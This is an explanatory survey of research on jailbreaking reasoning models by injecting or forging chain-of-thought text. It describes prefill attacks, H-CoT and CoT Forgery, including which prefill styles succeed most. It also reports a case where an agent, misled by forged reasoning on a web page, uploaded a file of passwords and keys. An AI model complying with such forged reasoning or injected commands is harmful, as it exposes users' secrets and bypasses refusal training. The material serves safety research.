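# Injecting text into a reasoning model's chain of thought, and how reasoning length affects safety

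## How a reasoning model's chain of thought affects its answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. Special markers usually separate the two. Developers build models this way because the extra text improves results on mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. Users can no longer turn off reasoning in some current commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn it off, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, and users of Claude Opus 5.5 cannot turn it off either, according to *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's documentation.

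Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request. Because the answer depends on the chain of thought, researchers have asked whether someone can jailbreak a model by reasoning injection. This means placing text in the chain of thought, or placing text elsewhere that the model treats as its chain of thought. Researchers have also asked whether a model becomes more or less safe when it reasons for longer.

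### One stream of tokens

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. That token joins the text and the next step begins. In a reasoning model the order is prompt, chain of thought, answer. With x for the prompt, c for the chain of thought and a for the answer:

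P(c, a | x) = P(c | x) × P(a | x, c)

P(c | x) is the probability that the model writes the chain of thought c given the prompt x, and P(a | x, c) is the probability that it gives the answer a given both. The second probability does not depend on where c came from, so if someone replaces c with other text, the model computes its answer from the replacement in the same way.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measures how strongly refusals depend on the chain of thought in four open-weight models. The researchers generated five chains for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, sampled five answers from each chain, and scored every answer for compliance from 0 to 1. For example, if a prompt had two chains, and every answer scored 0 from one and 1 from the other, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each chain.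 Fixing the chain substantially reduced the standard deviation in all four models. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, but this model refused so often that its answers varied little to begin with.

The same researchers studied prompts whose outcome varied between chains of thought, and regenerated the rest of the reasoning after each sentence. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), the first few sentences mostly determined whether it would refuse, and often the first sentence alone did. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome was settled more gradually.

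A model does not always follow the text in its own chain. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains from nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems, altered one point in each, and had the model continue. The alterations included a wrong step, an invented fact and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer. Early alterations did more damage than late ones, and irrelevant or misleading text more than tripled the length of some chains. The conditions favoured recovery because every model could already solve every problem. An arithmetic mistake also tends to contradict later steps, and it is not obvious that reasoning which drifts towards a harmful answer would contradict anything.

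### Why there is no record of authorship

A model receives the system's instructions, the user's message, documents that a tool fetched and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence. Role tags mark which parts come from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The format in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also has a separate channel for reasoning, and it ranks the roles, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to follow such a ranking, and compared models without one to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Reasoning is unusual in this scheme because, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the tag around a chain of thought marks text that the model should trust and act on.

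Tags are themselves tokens in the sequence. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out what follows from this. A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the same token gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. The model also receives each token's position, which gives a location and not an author. Pant and colleagues then ask how well any classifier could tell trusted from untrusted text using the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

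½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text have identical distributions to 1 when the distributions never overlap. Instructions and data share ordinary words, so at the level of embeddings they overlap and the error is above zero. In deeper layers, where the tags have had a chance to influence the text around them, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their result rules out a guarantee. It gives no estimate of how often a real model gets the author wrong.

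Standard models give a word the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposed applying a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so that the same word has a different embedding in each.

A model can infer authorship from the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat-trained models are much more certain of the next token when they continue their own writing than when they continue another model's. A base model without chat training did not show this effect. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, put text into models' own turns and then asked whether someone had inserted it. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that contradicted its usual preferences, and it never flagged its own text. With the most helpful questioning, it caught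 95% of insertions into its reasoning. It often returned to its usual answer without flagging anything. The preferences were trivial, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, and in longer transcripts of agents at work the model sometimes relied on leftover formatting. Some models can therefore spot some foreign text, depending on the cues it contains.

### Refusal training and the first few tokens

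Developers have mostly taught refusal in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it writes its own replies, and a reward favours the ones people prefer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly changed the first few tokens of the output in non-reasoning chat models. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama and Gemma with their base models, token by token, over a set of harmful answers, and found that the two versions differed sharply at the start and much less after that.

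Much of the models' safety depended on the opening words of their responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which had no safety training, begin with a refusal phrase, its share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also tested prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's output and having the model continue from there. As they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models went from almost never producing harmful content to producing it more than half the time.

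Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. The example replies that people write do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what follows one. The measurements come from small models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for the claim.

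A chat model without reasoning has to commit to an approach at the first token of its reply. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first, which could help it work out what a request is for or recover from a bad start. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about OpenAI's safety policies at this stage. Reasoning could also make the answer worse, because the answer depends partly on each sentence of the reasoning, and there is more text for someone to influence.

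In the available counts, answers are safe more often when the reasoning before them is safe. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, labelled the reasoning and the answers of DeepSeek's R1 models separately. For one set of plainly harmful requests, their figures work out to 96% safe answers after safe reasoning and 39% after unsafe reasoning. For a set of disguised requests, the figures are 88% and 18%. This is only a correlation, since a difficult prompt can make both the reasoning and the answer unsafe. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reported a similar pattern for four models on 1,000 disguised requests. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, but when it turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

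### Three routes of influence

The most direct way to influence a chain of thought is to write part of it. Someone supplies the opening or edits the text partway through, and the model continues from there. This requires control over the model's own turn, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Because the request stays the same, a change in the refusal rate must come from the altered reasoning. Such experiments provide less evidence about what an ordinary user of a hosted service could achieve.

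An attacker can imitate the model's reasoning without such control. The attacker writes text in the style of that reasoning and sends it as a user message, or plants it in a web page or file that a tool will fetch. The tags around the text correctly mark it as coming from outside the model. The attack works if the model relies on the style instead of the tags to identify the text's source, a failure Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

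A user can also change what the model reasons about by adding a harmful request to a long, harmless task, such as a puzzle. This is not reasoning injection, because the model still writes all of its own reasoning. A drop in refusals is harder to explain in this case, because the amount of reasoning, its subject and the position of the harmful request can all change together.

### Three meanings of length

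Studies of "reasoning length" differ in what they vary. The number of reasoning tokens covers only the chain of thought, while the total output also includes the answer. Commercial services usually put their hard limit on the total. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model can reach this limit while still reasoning and return no visible answer. This matters for safety tests because an empty reply contains nothing harmful but is not a refusal.

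The reasoning-effort setting of a commercial service is a level such as low, medium or high. Anthropic describes its own version as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects tool calls and replies as well as reasoning, and the same level can produce different amounts of reasoning in successive models. The amount also depends heavily on the task. *BiasTrace* (2026) measured gpt-oss-120b on questions about social bias and found an average of 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, where at least half the responses contained no reasoning. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI. Some services have instead offered a thinking budget, a number of tokens that the model may use for its chain of thought. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*,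 the documentation for its Gemini 2.5 models, those models might overshoot or undershoot the budget.

A finding that a model is safer at high effort than at low effort is therefore about the effort setting. Researchers can extend it to reasoning length only if they report how many tokens the model wrote.

### Benchmarks, judges and measures

Experiments in this area need a collection of harmful requests and a way to score the replies. Five collections recur:

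- AdvBench has 520 requests, which a language model wrote. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, criticised it for repetition and noted that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions.
- StrongREJECT is the replacement that Souly and colleagues built, with 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all prohibit. They checked that each request has a specific answer which a grader can verify.
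- HarmBench is a wider framework for comparing attacks and defences. *HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. Its requests include some that come with a realistic context, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that such context makes jailbreaks considerably more likely to succeed.
- *SORRY-Bench* (2024) sorts unsafe requests by a taxonomy of its own and measures refusal.
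- WildJailbreak contains disguised requests. A language model wrote them using tactics from real users' conversations.

The measured safety rate depends heavily on the test prompts. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to a sample of 60 StrongREJECT requests were safe, compared with 72.4% for 50 WildJailbreak prompts.

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so researchers use automated judges. The simplest kind searches for refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies, and phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many replies that did not refuse were useless to an attacker, partly because the jailbreaks had also made the models less capable. The StrongREJECT judge allows for this:

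score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a vague reply scores low even if the model did not refuse. On average, this method's scores were neither much higher nor much lower than the human ratings, and the same was true of HarmBench's judge. Long reasoning may be harder to judge. On 272 responses from reasoning models, Jiang and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge agreed with human labels 80.9% of the time, and Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, agreed 88.2% of the time.

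The two most common summary figures are attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attacked model complied, and Safe@1, the share of sampled responses that a safety classifier labels safe. The two don't necessarily add up to 100%, because a reply can contain unsafe material without complying, and because some judges are given the chain of thought while others see only the answer.

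Small samples also add error. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of the 50 WildJailbreak prompts, and at least three of DeepSeek-R1's five responses were safe for 36 of the prompts (72%). The standard error of a proportion p over n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.063, or about 6 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 84%. A smaller model in the same family scored 74%, a difference of one prompt. Sampling more responses to the same prompts reduces the error less than the number of responses suggests, because responses to one prompt tend to be similar. With 313 prompts, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, but this excludes the judge's mistakes, which adding prompts does not reduce.

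## Experiments that write directly into the model's reasoning

In most of the experiments below, researchers insert text into the model's own output. The provider of a hosted model decides whether to allow this, so the success rates do not apply to a user who can only send messages.

### Answers within and between chains

Yamaguchi and colleagues first studied reasoning that the model had written itself. They compared the variation among the five answers that followed each chain of thought with the variation among all 25 answers to the same prompt. If a model decides whether to refuse or comply before it starts to reason, the two should be about equal.

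The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the compliance scores for all the answers to each prompt, and then for only the answers that followed the same chain of thought. The average standard deviation, taken over prompts in the first case and over prompts and chains in the second, fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 0.230 to 0.118 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 0.105 to 0.065 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in gpt-oss-20b. For this comparison they added 500 borderline prompts to the original 1,946, because some models, particularly gpt-oss-20b, refused so many of the original prompts.

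Some of the fall would appear even if the chain had no effect, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25. If every answer had a 5% chance of complying regardless of the chain before it, the expected standard deviation would be about 0.18 across 25 answers and 0.09 within groups of five. The averages for the DeepSeek and Qwen models are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For a request about identity theft, the researchers sampled ten answers after each of five chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model complied every time after two of the chains and refused every time after the other three. Such a clean split would almost never happen by chance. A prompt that the model always refuses is harder to interpret, because the model may have decided before reasoning or may have reasoned its way to the same conclusion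 each time.

### Opening sentences

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled the reasoning sentence by sentence on 32 selected prompts per model and found that the first sentence often determined the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B but not in gpt-oss-20b. To test the first sentence alone, they took opening sentences from the distilled Llama model's own chains and had the model continue from each one 15 times. For the identity theft request, one opening led to a mean compliance score of 0.98 and another to 0.00. Both described the same crime, but the first presented it as something the model was trying to work out, while the second noted that someone was asking about it.

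This difference in framing appeared for several other requests, but it does not explain all the differences in scores. For a request about stealing personal data, two openings that both treated the theft as the model's own question scored 0.98 and 0.48.

The same sentences had similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where the two identity theft openings scored 1.00 and 0.13. DeepSeek distilled both models from about 800,000 samples of DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers suggest that both models learned from R1 to associate certain openings with refusal, though they did not test R1 itself.

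The model had written every sentence used in this experiment in an earlier run, so no attacker was involved. The results show how much a refusal can depend on which of several likely openings the model samples.

The contrast with gpt-oss-20b has several possible causes. OpenAI trained that model to reason about safety policies, whereas DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models. The models also differ in size, and different prompts were selected for each. The prompts listed for the distilled model include the identity theft request, while those for gpt-oss-20b include a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. A model may deliberate longer when a request is debatable.

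The scores are somewhat uncertain. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, which was also one of the four tested models, and its scores on 200 responses differed slightly from those of GPT-4o-mini, the usual model for this judge.

### Complete chains and prefilled answers

An attacker would want to go further and supply the whole chain of thought. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested this on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They either left the start of the answer to the model, prefilled a fixed phrase of agreement, or prefilled a phrase that referred to the particular request, and they tried each option with and without injected harmful reasoning. Testing these six combinations with 100 AdvBench prompts on each model made 1,800 cases.

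For each request, a model without safety training wrote a chain of reasoning that planned how to carry it out. The researchers ended every chain with the same sentence, meant to discourage the target model from reasoning further. They inserted the chain into DeepSeek V4 Flash's reasoning. For the other two models, they placed an imitation of a reasoning section at the start of the reply, so those results are about forged reasoning in the visible output.

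The judge received only the text that the model added. It counted an attack as a success if the model produced enough harmful material, even if the model later stopped. It counted an attack as a partial success if the model wrote more than one harmful sentence and then stopped. The table gives the attack success rate, with partial successes in parentheses.

| Start of the answer | Injected reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
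|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | No | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Fixed phrase | No | 78% (1%) | 19% (22%) | 1% (2%) |
| Request-specific phrase | No | 83% (0%) | 56% (2%) | 1% (1%) |
| Left to the model | Yes | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Fixed phrase | Yes | 99% (0%) | 65% (3%) | 1% (8%) |
| Request-specific phrase | Yes | 97% (0%) | 76% (1%) | 0% (5%) |

Injected reasoning had no measurable effect on any of the models by itself, but it had a large effect on two of them when combined with a prefilled answer. In DeepSeek V4 Flash, it added 46 percentage points to the success rate of the fixed phrase and 20 points to that of the request-specific phrase. This would have been easy to miss without the factorial design. Testing injected reasoning alone would have suggested that it was harmless, and testing only the combination could not have separated its effect from that of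 the prefilled answer. Injected reasoning alone could still have a weak effect, since 0 successes in 100 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Brůna and colleagues attribute the null result to where the inserted text ended. The injected chain ended with a complete sentence, which many continuations could plausibly follow, including the refusals that safety training favours. The prefilled answers stopped mid-sentence, and the most likely way to finish the sentence was to comply.

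The explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the token probabilities. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of the answer, as Qi and colleagues found in chat models. Testing a prefilled answer that ended with a complete sentence would help distinguish the two, but they did not do this.

They had also expected DeepSeek V4 Flash to resist prefilled answers because it could reconsider in its reasoning. It complied less often than Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and they count this as partial support for their prediction. But the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that reconsidering caused the lower compliance. In the 22% of cases that were partial successes, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote harmful text before it stopped.

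Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, so a developer can build a model that resists these particular attacks. The experiment does not show how Anthropic did this. Brůna and colleagues note that the result would be consistent with a model's ability to notice text it did not write.

DeepSeek V4 Flash also served as the judge, so it graded its own answers. One of the researchers checked its scores by hand, but only for the 100 DeepSeek V4 Flash responses with injected reasoning and the fixed phrase, and agreed with 92 of them. The mean error was 0.09 on the three-point scale, so seven of the eight disagreements were by one point and one was by two, a success scored as a failure or the reverse. Errors of this size could not explain the difference between 0% and 65%, but they could affect smaller differences, such as the one between 97% and 99%. Nobody checked the scores for the other two models.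 The prompts also limit the findings, because AdvBench is repetitive and consists of blunt requests that recent models nearly always refuse.

### Prefill in open-weight models

Three models are too few to show how common this weakness is. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3, Llama 4, gpt-oss, Kimi and GLM families. Their main benchmark was ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill, for 115 attempts per request. In reasoning models, they placed the prefill at the start of the chain of thought and left the chain open for the model to continue.

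They report two success rates. One counts a request as a success if any of the 115 attempts worked. The other uses only the best kind of prefill, with five attempts per request. The first rate describes a persistent attacker's success and can be high even when each attempt rarely works. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, 69% of requests would succeed at least once. The researchers therefore also made 115 attempts per request without a prefill for comparison. Two automated judges scored each response, and an attempt counted as a success only if both rated the response as strongly helpful to the harmful goal.

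| Model | Where the prefill went | No prefill, any attempt | Prefill, any attempt | Prefill, best kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Reasoning | 83% | 99% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Reasoning | 9% | 100% | 92% |
| GLM-4.7 | Reasoning | 16% | 96% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Reasoning | 1% | 75% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning | 1% | 25% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Answer, after empty reasoning | 30% | 100% | 91% |

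Most of these models were highly vulnerable to a prefill in the reasoning. The main exception was gpt-oss-120b, which usually explained in its reasoning why it could not allow the request and then refused. It lost this protection when the researchers left its reasoning empty and prefilled the answer. Emptying the reasoning without any prefill raised its rate from 1% to 30%, so this model's refusals depend partly on being able to reason.

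For the other reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues' figures should be read differently from those of Brůna and colleagues, because they count an attack as successful if the harmful material appears in the chain of thought, even when the model then refuses in its answer. Successful attacks usually produced the material there, and many of the models did then refuse. Struppek and colleagues count these cases because the reasoning often contained organised instructions or working code. This makes sense for an open-weight model, since whoever runs it can read the reasoning. On a service that hides the chain of thought, the user would see only a refusal.

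This choice also affects the comparison between reasoning and no reasoning. Without a prefill, Qwen3-32B produced harmful material for 66% of requests when it reasoned and 9% when the researchers skipped its reasoning. In contrast, gpt-oss-120b produced harmful material less often when it reasoned. Skipping the reasoning removes one of the two places where harmful text could appear, so the Qwen3-32B figures cannot show whether reasoning made the answers themselves less safe.

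The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. For gpt-oss-120b with prefilled reasoning, one judge found at least one success for 84% of requests and the other for 40%. The 25% in the table is the share of requests for which both judges accepted the same response. The researchers inspected some responses by hand and found that the judges had made a few errors in each direction, but they did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct.

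The kinds of prefill differed widely in effect. A complete sentence of general agreement succeeded on an average of 20% of requests across six large models, while an unfinished opening that referred to the request succeeded on 67%. This fits Brůna and colleagues' explanation for their null result, although the two openings differ in content as well as in how they end.

Prefills written for a particular model worked even better. Struppek and colleagues studied how gpt-oss usually assesses a borderline request, then wrote a prefill that imitated this assessment and ended by calling the request acceptable. This raised the success rate for prefilled reasoning to 92%. A similar approach raised the rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32% to 55%. A model's resistance to a general prefill is therefore poor evidence that it will resist a tailored one.

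The tailored prefill also did less damage to the model's other abilities. Gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96% on a mathematics test. Its accuracy fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill, when its reasoning was left empty, and by about 5 points with the tailored prefill. Skipping the reasoning would therefore help an attacker less than the success rates suggest if the request needs complex reasoning.

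Larger models were not safer in general. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the rate for any attempt rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

Someone who has a model's weights also has options other than prefilling. Other developers had edited gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Thinking to stop them refusing, and these modified versions complied with 98% and 78% of the same requests without any prefill.

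Part of the effect comes from where the text is placed. Li, Zhen and colleagues showed this with 32 open-weight models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026). They had a language model turn each harmful request into the opening of a chain of thought, then placed this text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's response. It raised the attack success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points in the user's message and by 35 to 41 points in the response. Since the wording was the same, the difference must come from the text's position and the role tags around it. Li and colleagues also count harmful reasoning as a success, and their averages include chat models that do not reason.

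### Why one sentence can matter more than a whole chain

In one experiment, a single sentence in the reasoning determined whether a model refused, but in another, a complete harmful chain had no effect. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

The two studies used different kinds of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which the standard deviation of scores across all answers was at least 0.43. If every score is 0 or 1, this means the model complied between about 25% and 75% of the time. Brůna and colleagues used prompts that their three models almost always refused, complying in one of 300 cases before any attack.

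The same influence can change a model's compliance rate by very different amounts, depending on how often the model complied before. Suppose some text multiplies the odds of compliance by ten. A model that complied 50% of the time would then comply 91% of the time, while one that complied 0.1% of the time would comply 1% of the time. A test with 100 prompts would probably miss the increase from 0.1% to 1%.

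The experiments also differ in what the model could do after the inserted text. With x for the prompt, s for an inserted sentence, r for the rest of the reasoning and a for the answer:

P(a | x, s) = Σᵣ P(r | x, s) × P(a | x, s, r)

The sum runs over every way the reasoning could continue. An injected sentence that the model can continue from can therefore change the answer by changing the reasoning that follows, and the effect of a small early change can grow. Brůna and colleagues instead supplied a finished chain and tried to prevent further reasoning, so their chain had to affect the answer directly, where refusal training is strongest.

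Injected reasoning that the model is left to continue can change its answers, even on prompts that were not selected for this effect. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning and had other models continue from them. They used all 313 StrongREJECT requests, prefilled no answers, and judged only the final answer. In the DeepSeek-R1 distilled family, the 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35% when it continued from the least safe model's reasoning. Continuing from the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning raised the smallest model's share from 14% to 51%.

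Qwen3-4B belongs to a different family, and its rate of safe answers fell from 95% to 77% after the unsafe opening. The null result for complete chains therefore does not apply to all reasoning injection. However, most of the models Peng and colleagues tested already gave many unsafe answers, which made them easier to influence than the models in the factorial experiment.

When the chain of thought is left open, the model can also recover from the injected text, but models differ in how well they do so. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, started models' reasoning with text about an unrelated question. Large models recognised nearly all such text as irrelevant when asked directly, but often continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers examined 30 failures in a 70-billion-parameter model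 and found that it had carried on with the unrelated question in 28 of them.

Yang and colleagues then asked models a harmless question and inserted a harmful one into their reasoning. In each of three model families, the smallest model was the least likely to answer the harmful question. When the researchers put the harmful question in the user's message instead, the larger distilled DeepSeek models were more robust than the smaller ones. So a model's resistance to harmful messages is a poor guide to its resistance to harmful text in its reasoning.

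Closing the chain of thought can make an attack stronger. When Struppek and colleagues ended the reasoning of Qwen3-Next Thinking straight after their tailored prefill, the success rate rose from 55% to 84%, even without a prefilled answer. Their prefill contained an assessment that the request was acceptable, whereas the chains in the factorial experiment contained a plan for carrying it out. A model trained to check requests in its reasoning may respond more to a forged check than to a forged plan, but no experiment has compared the two on the same model.

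Training probably also affects how easily injected text influences a model. The distilled DeepSeek models, which learned to reason by imitation, were easy to influence in every experiment that included them. The gpt-oss models, which learned to reason about safety policies, resisted general prefills in their reasoning. Responses to injection also vary among models with safety training. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that three open-weight models differed in their sensitivity to reasoning markers and writing style across 6,000 fixed injections.

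The effect of inserted text may also depend on where the text comes from. Yamaguchi and colleagues used sentences that the model had written itself, while Brůna and colleagues used chains from a different and much older model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that artificial edits to the reasoning had small and unstable effects on decision-making tasks compared with text selected from the model's own samples. The experiment by Peng and colleagues shows that text from another model can still work, but both models there had usually learned from DeepSeek-R1 and probably reasoned in a similar style.

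Finally, the experiments count different things as success. Yamaguchi and colleagues and Peng and colleagues scored only the answer, so their results show that changing the reasoning can change what the user reads. Struppek and colleagues and Li and colleagues also counted harmful text in the reasoning. If a model continues a harmful chain of thought but refuses in its answer, these last two groups would count a success and the first two a refusal.

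## Experiments that imitate a model's reasoning in outside text

In the experiments below, the attacker cannot write in the model's own turn, so they imitate its reasoning in a user message or a web page. One possible reason these attacks succeed is role confusion, in which the model judges where text came from by its style rather than its role tags.

### H-CoT

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported an early attack of this kind in *H-CoT*. They wrote 50 requests for criminal methods and framed each as teaching or professional training material. In January 2025, before any attack, OpenAI's o1 model refused them 99% of the time.

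The researchers divided a model's visible reasoning into two kinds. In "justification", the model considers whether its policy allows the request, and in "execution", it works on the task. They first rewrote o1's justification to say that the request was acceptable and added this to the user's message, but o1 still refused. They then replaced the justification with imitated execution reasoning, modeled on what o1 had written for a milder question about the same subject, and o1 usually complied.

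| Model | Attack success without H-CoT | With H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

Kuo and colleagues say in their abstract that refusal rates dropped from 98% to below 2%, and elsewhere they add that this happened "in some cases". On average, the attack failed in 5.4% of attempts on o1, 2.4% on o1-pro and 2.0% on o3-mini. These failures include harmless replies that were not refusals, so the refusal rates may have been lower.

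The last two rows are weaker evidence about the attack, because those models already complied with most of the requests. For nearly all requests to them, the researchers also reused reasoning from an attempt in which the same model had complied, so it is not surprising that the models complied again.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower success rates for H-CoT on later models. The team re-ran H-CoT on 100 HarmBench requests as a comparison for their own attack. H-CoT succeeded on 60% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% with o4-mini, 66% with Grok 3 Mini and 11% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With 100 requests, the first three rates are too close to tell apart, but the rate for Claude 4 Sonnet is clearly lower.

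The models, the requests and the judge all changed, so the lower rates do not show that models had become safer. HarmBench lacks the teaching scenarios that Kuo and colleagues wrote. The forged reasoning also has to suit each request, and a team re-running a rival method has less reason to perfect it.

Neither team tested why H-CoT works. Imitated execution reasoning has a recognisable style, but it also contains material about the task and leads the model straight into solving it. Separating the effect of style from the other two would require giving the model the same material in a different style.

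### Forged reasoning in chat messages and web pages

Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery to make that kind of test possible. For each harmful request, a separate language model wrote a passage that imitated the style of the target model's chain of thought and concluded that an invented policy allowed the request. The researchers sent the request and the passage in one user message and did not revise it if it failed.

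The researchers tested the forgery with all 313 StrongREJECT requests on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5, at maximum reasoning effort. Without the forgery, the models complied with 0–4% of the requests. Standard jailbreaks did no better, according to figures the researchers took from OpenAI's reports. With the forgery, the success rate rose above 80% for both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models.

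Ye and colleagues mention additional safety mechanisms in GPT-5, which could explain its lower rates, but they did not test this. Among models from other developers, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests with GLM-4.6, 84% with Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% with MiniMax-M2. They report no rates without the attack for these three, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the forgeries and judged the answers. As the judge, it was given only the request and the final answer, and it counted an attack as successful if the answer provided the requested information. Harmful text that appeared only in the chain of thought therefore did not count. Unlike the StrongREJECT judge, it did not rate how specific or convincing the answer was, so some successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

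The second test concerned prompt injection, an attack in which outside text contains instructions meant to take over an agent. The agent could use a command line and was asked to summarise a web page. Ye and colleagues hid a command in each of 100 Wikipedia pages, telling the agent to find a file of passwords and keys and upload it to an outside server. Each page had two versions, one with only the command and one that also had a paragraph of forged reasoning approving the command.

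The command alone succeeded in 26% of attempts with gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% with the other models. Adding the forged reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. An attempt counted as a success if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands. After reading the page, the agent noted in its own reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, but then accepted the forged justification and uploaded the file.

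With 100 pages, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the differences among the models may be due to chance. The increase over the command alone is far too large to be due to chance. However, the added paragraph gave the agent both a reason to comply and text in a familiar style, and this test cannot show which mattered.

### Changing the argument and changing the style

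Ye and colleagues separated the two using ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. Both ablations used the chat test.

In the first, they replaced the invented policies with absurd ones, such as that the request was acceptable because of the colour of the user's shirt. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones, so the models did not seem to check whether the stated reason made sense. The content may still have mattered, because every forgery concluded that the model could comply. Text in the same style that reached no conclusion, or concluded that the model should refuse, would have shown how much that conclusion mattered.

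In the second ablation, the language model that had written the forgeries rewrote them in ordinary prose while keeping the argument. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with sharp drops in all six models. That 10% is still higher than the 0–4% for the bare requests, so the argument may have had a small effect by itself.

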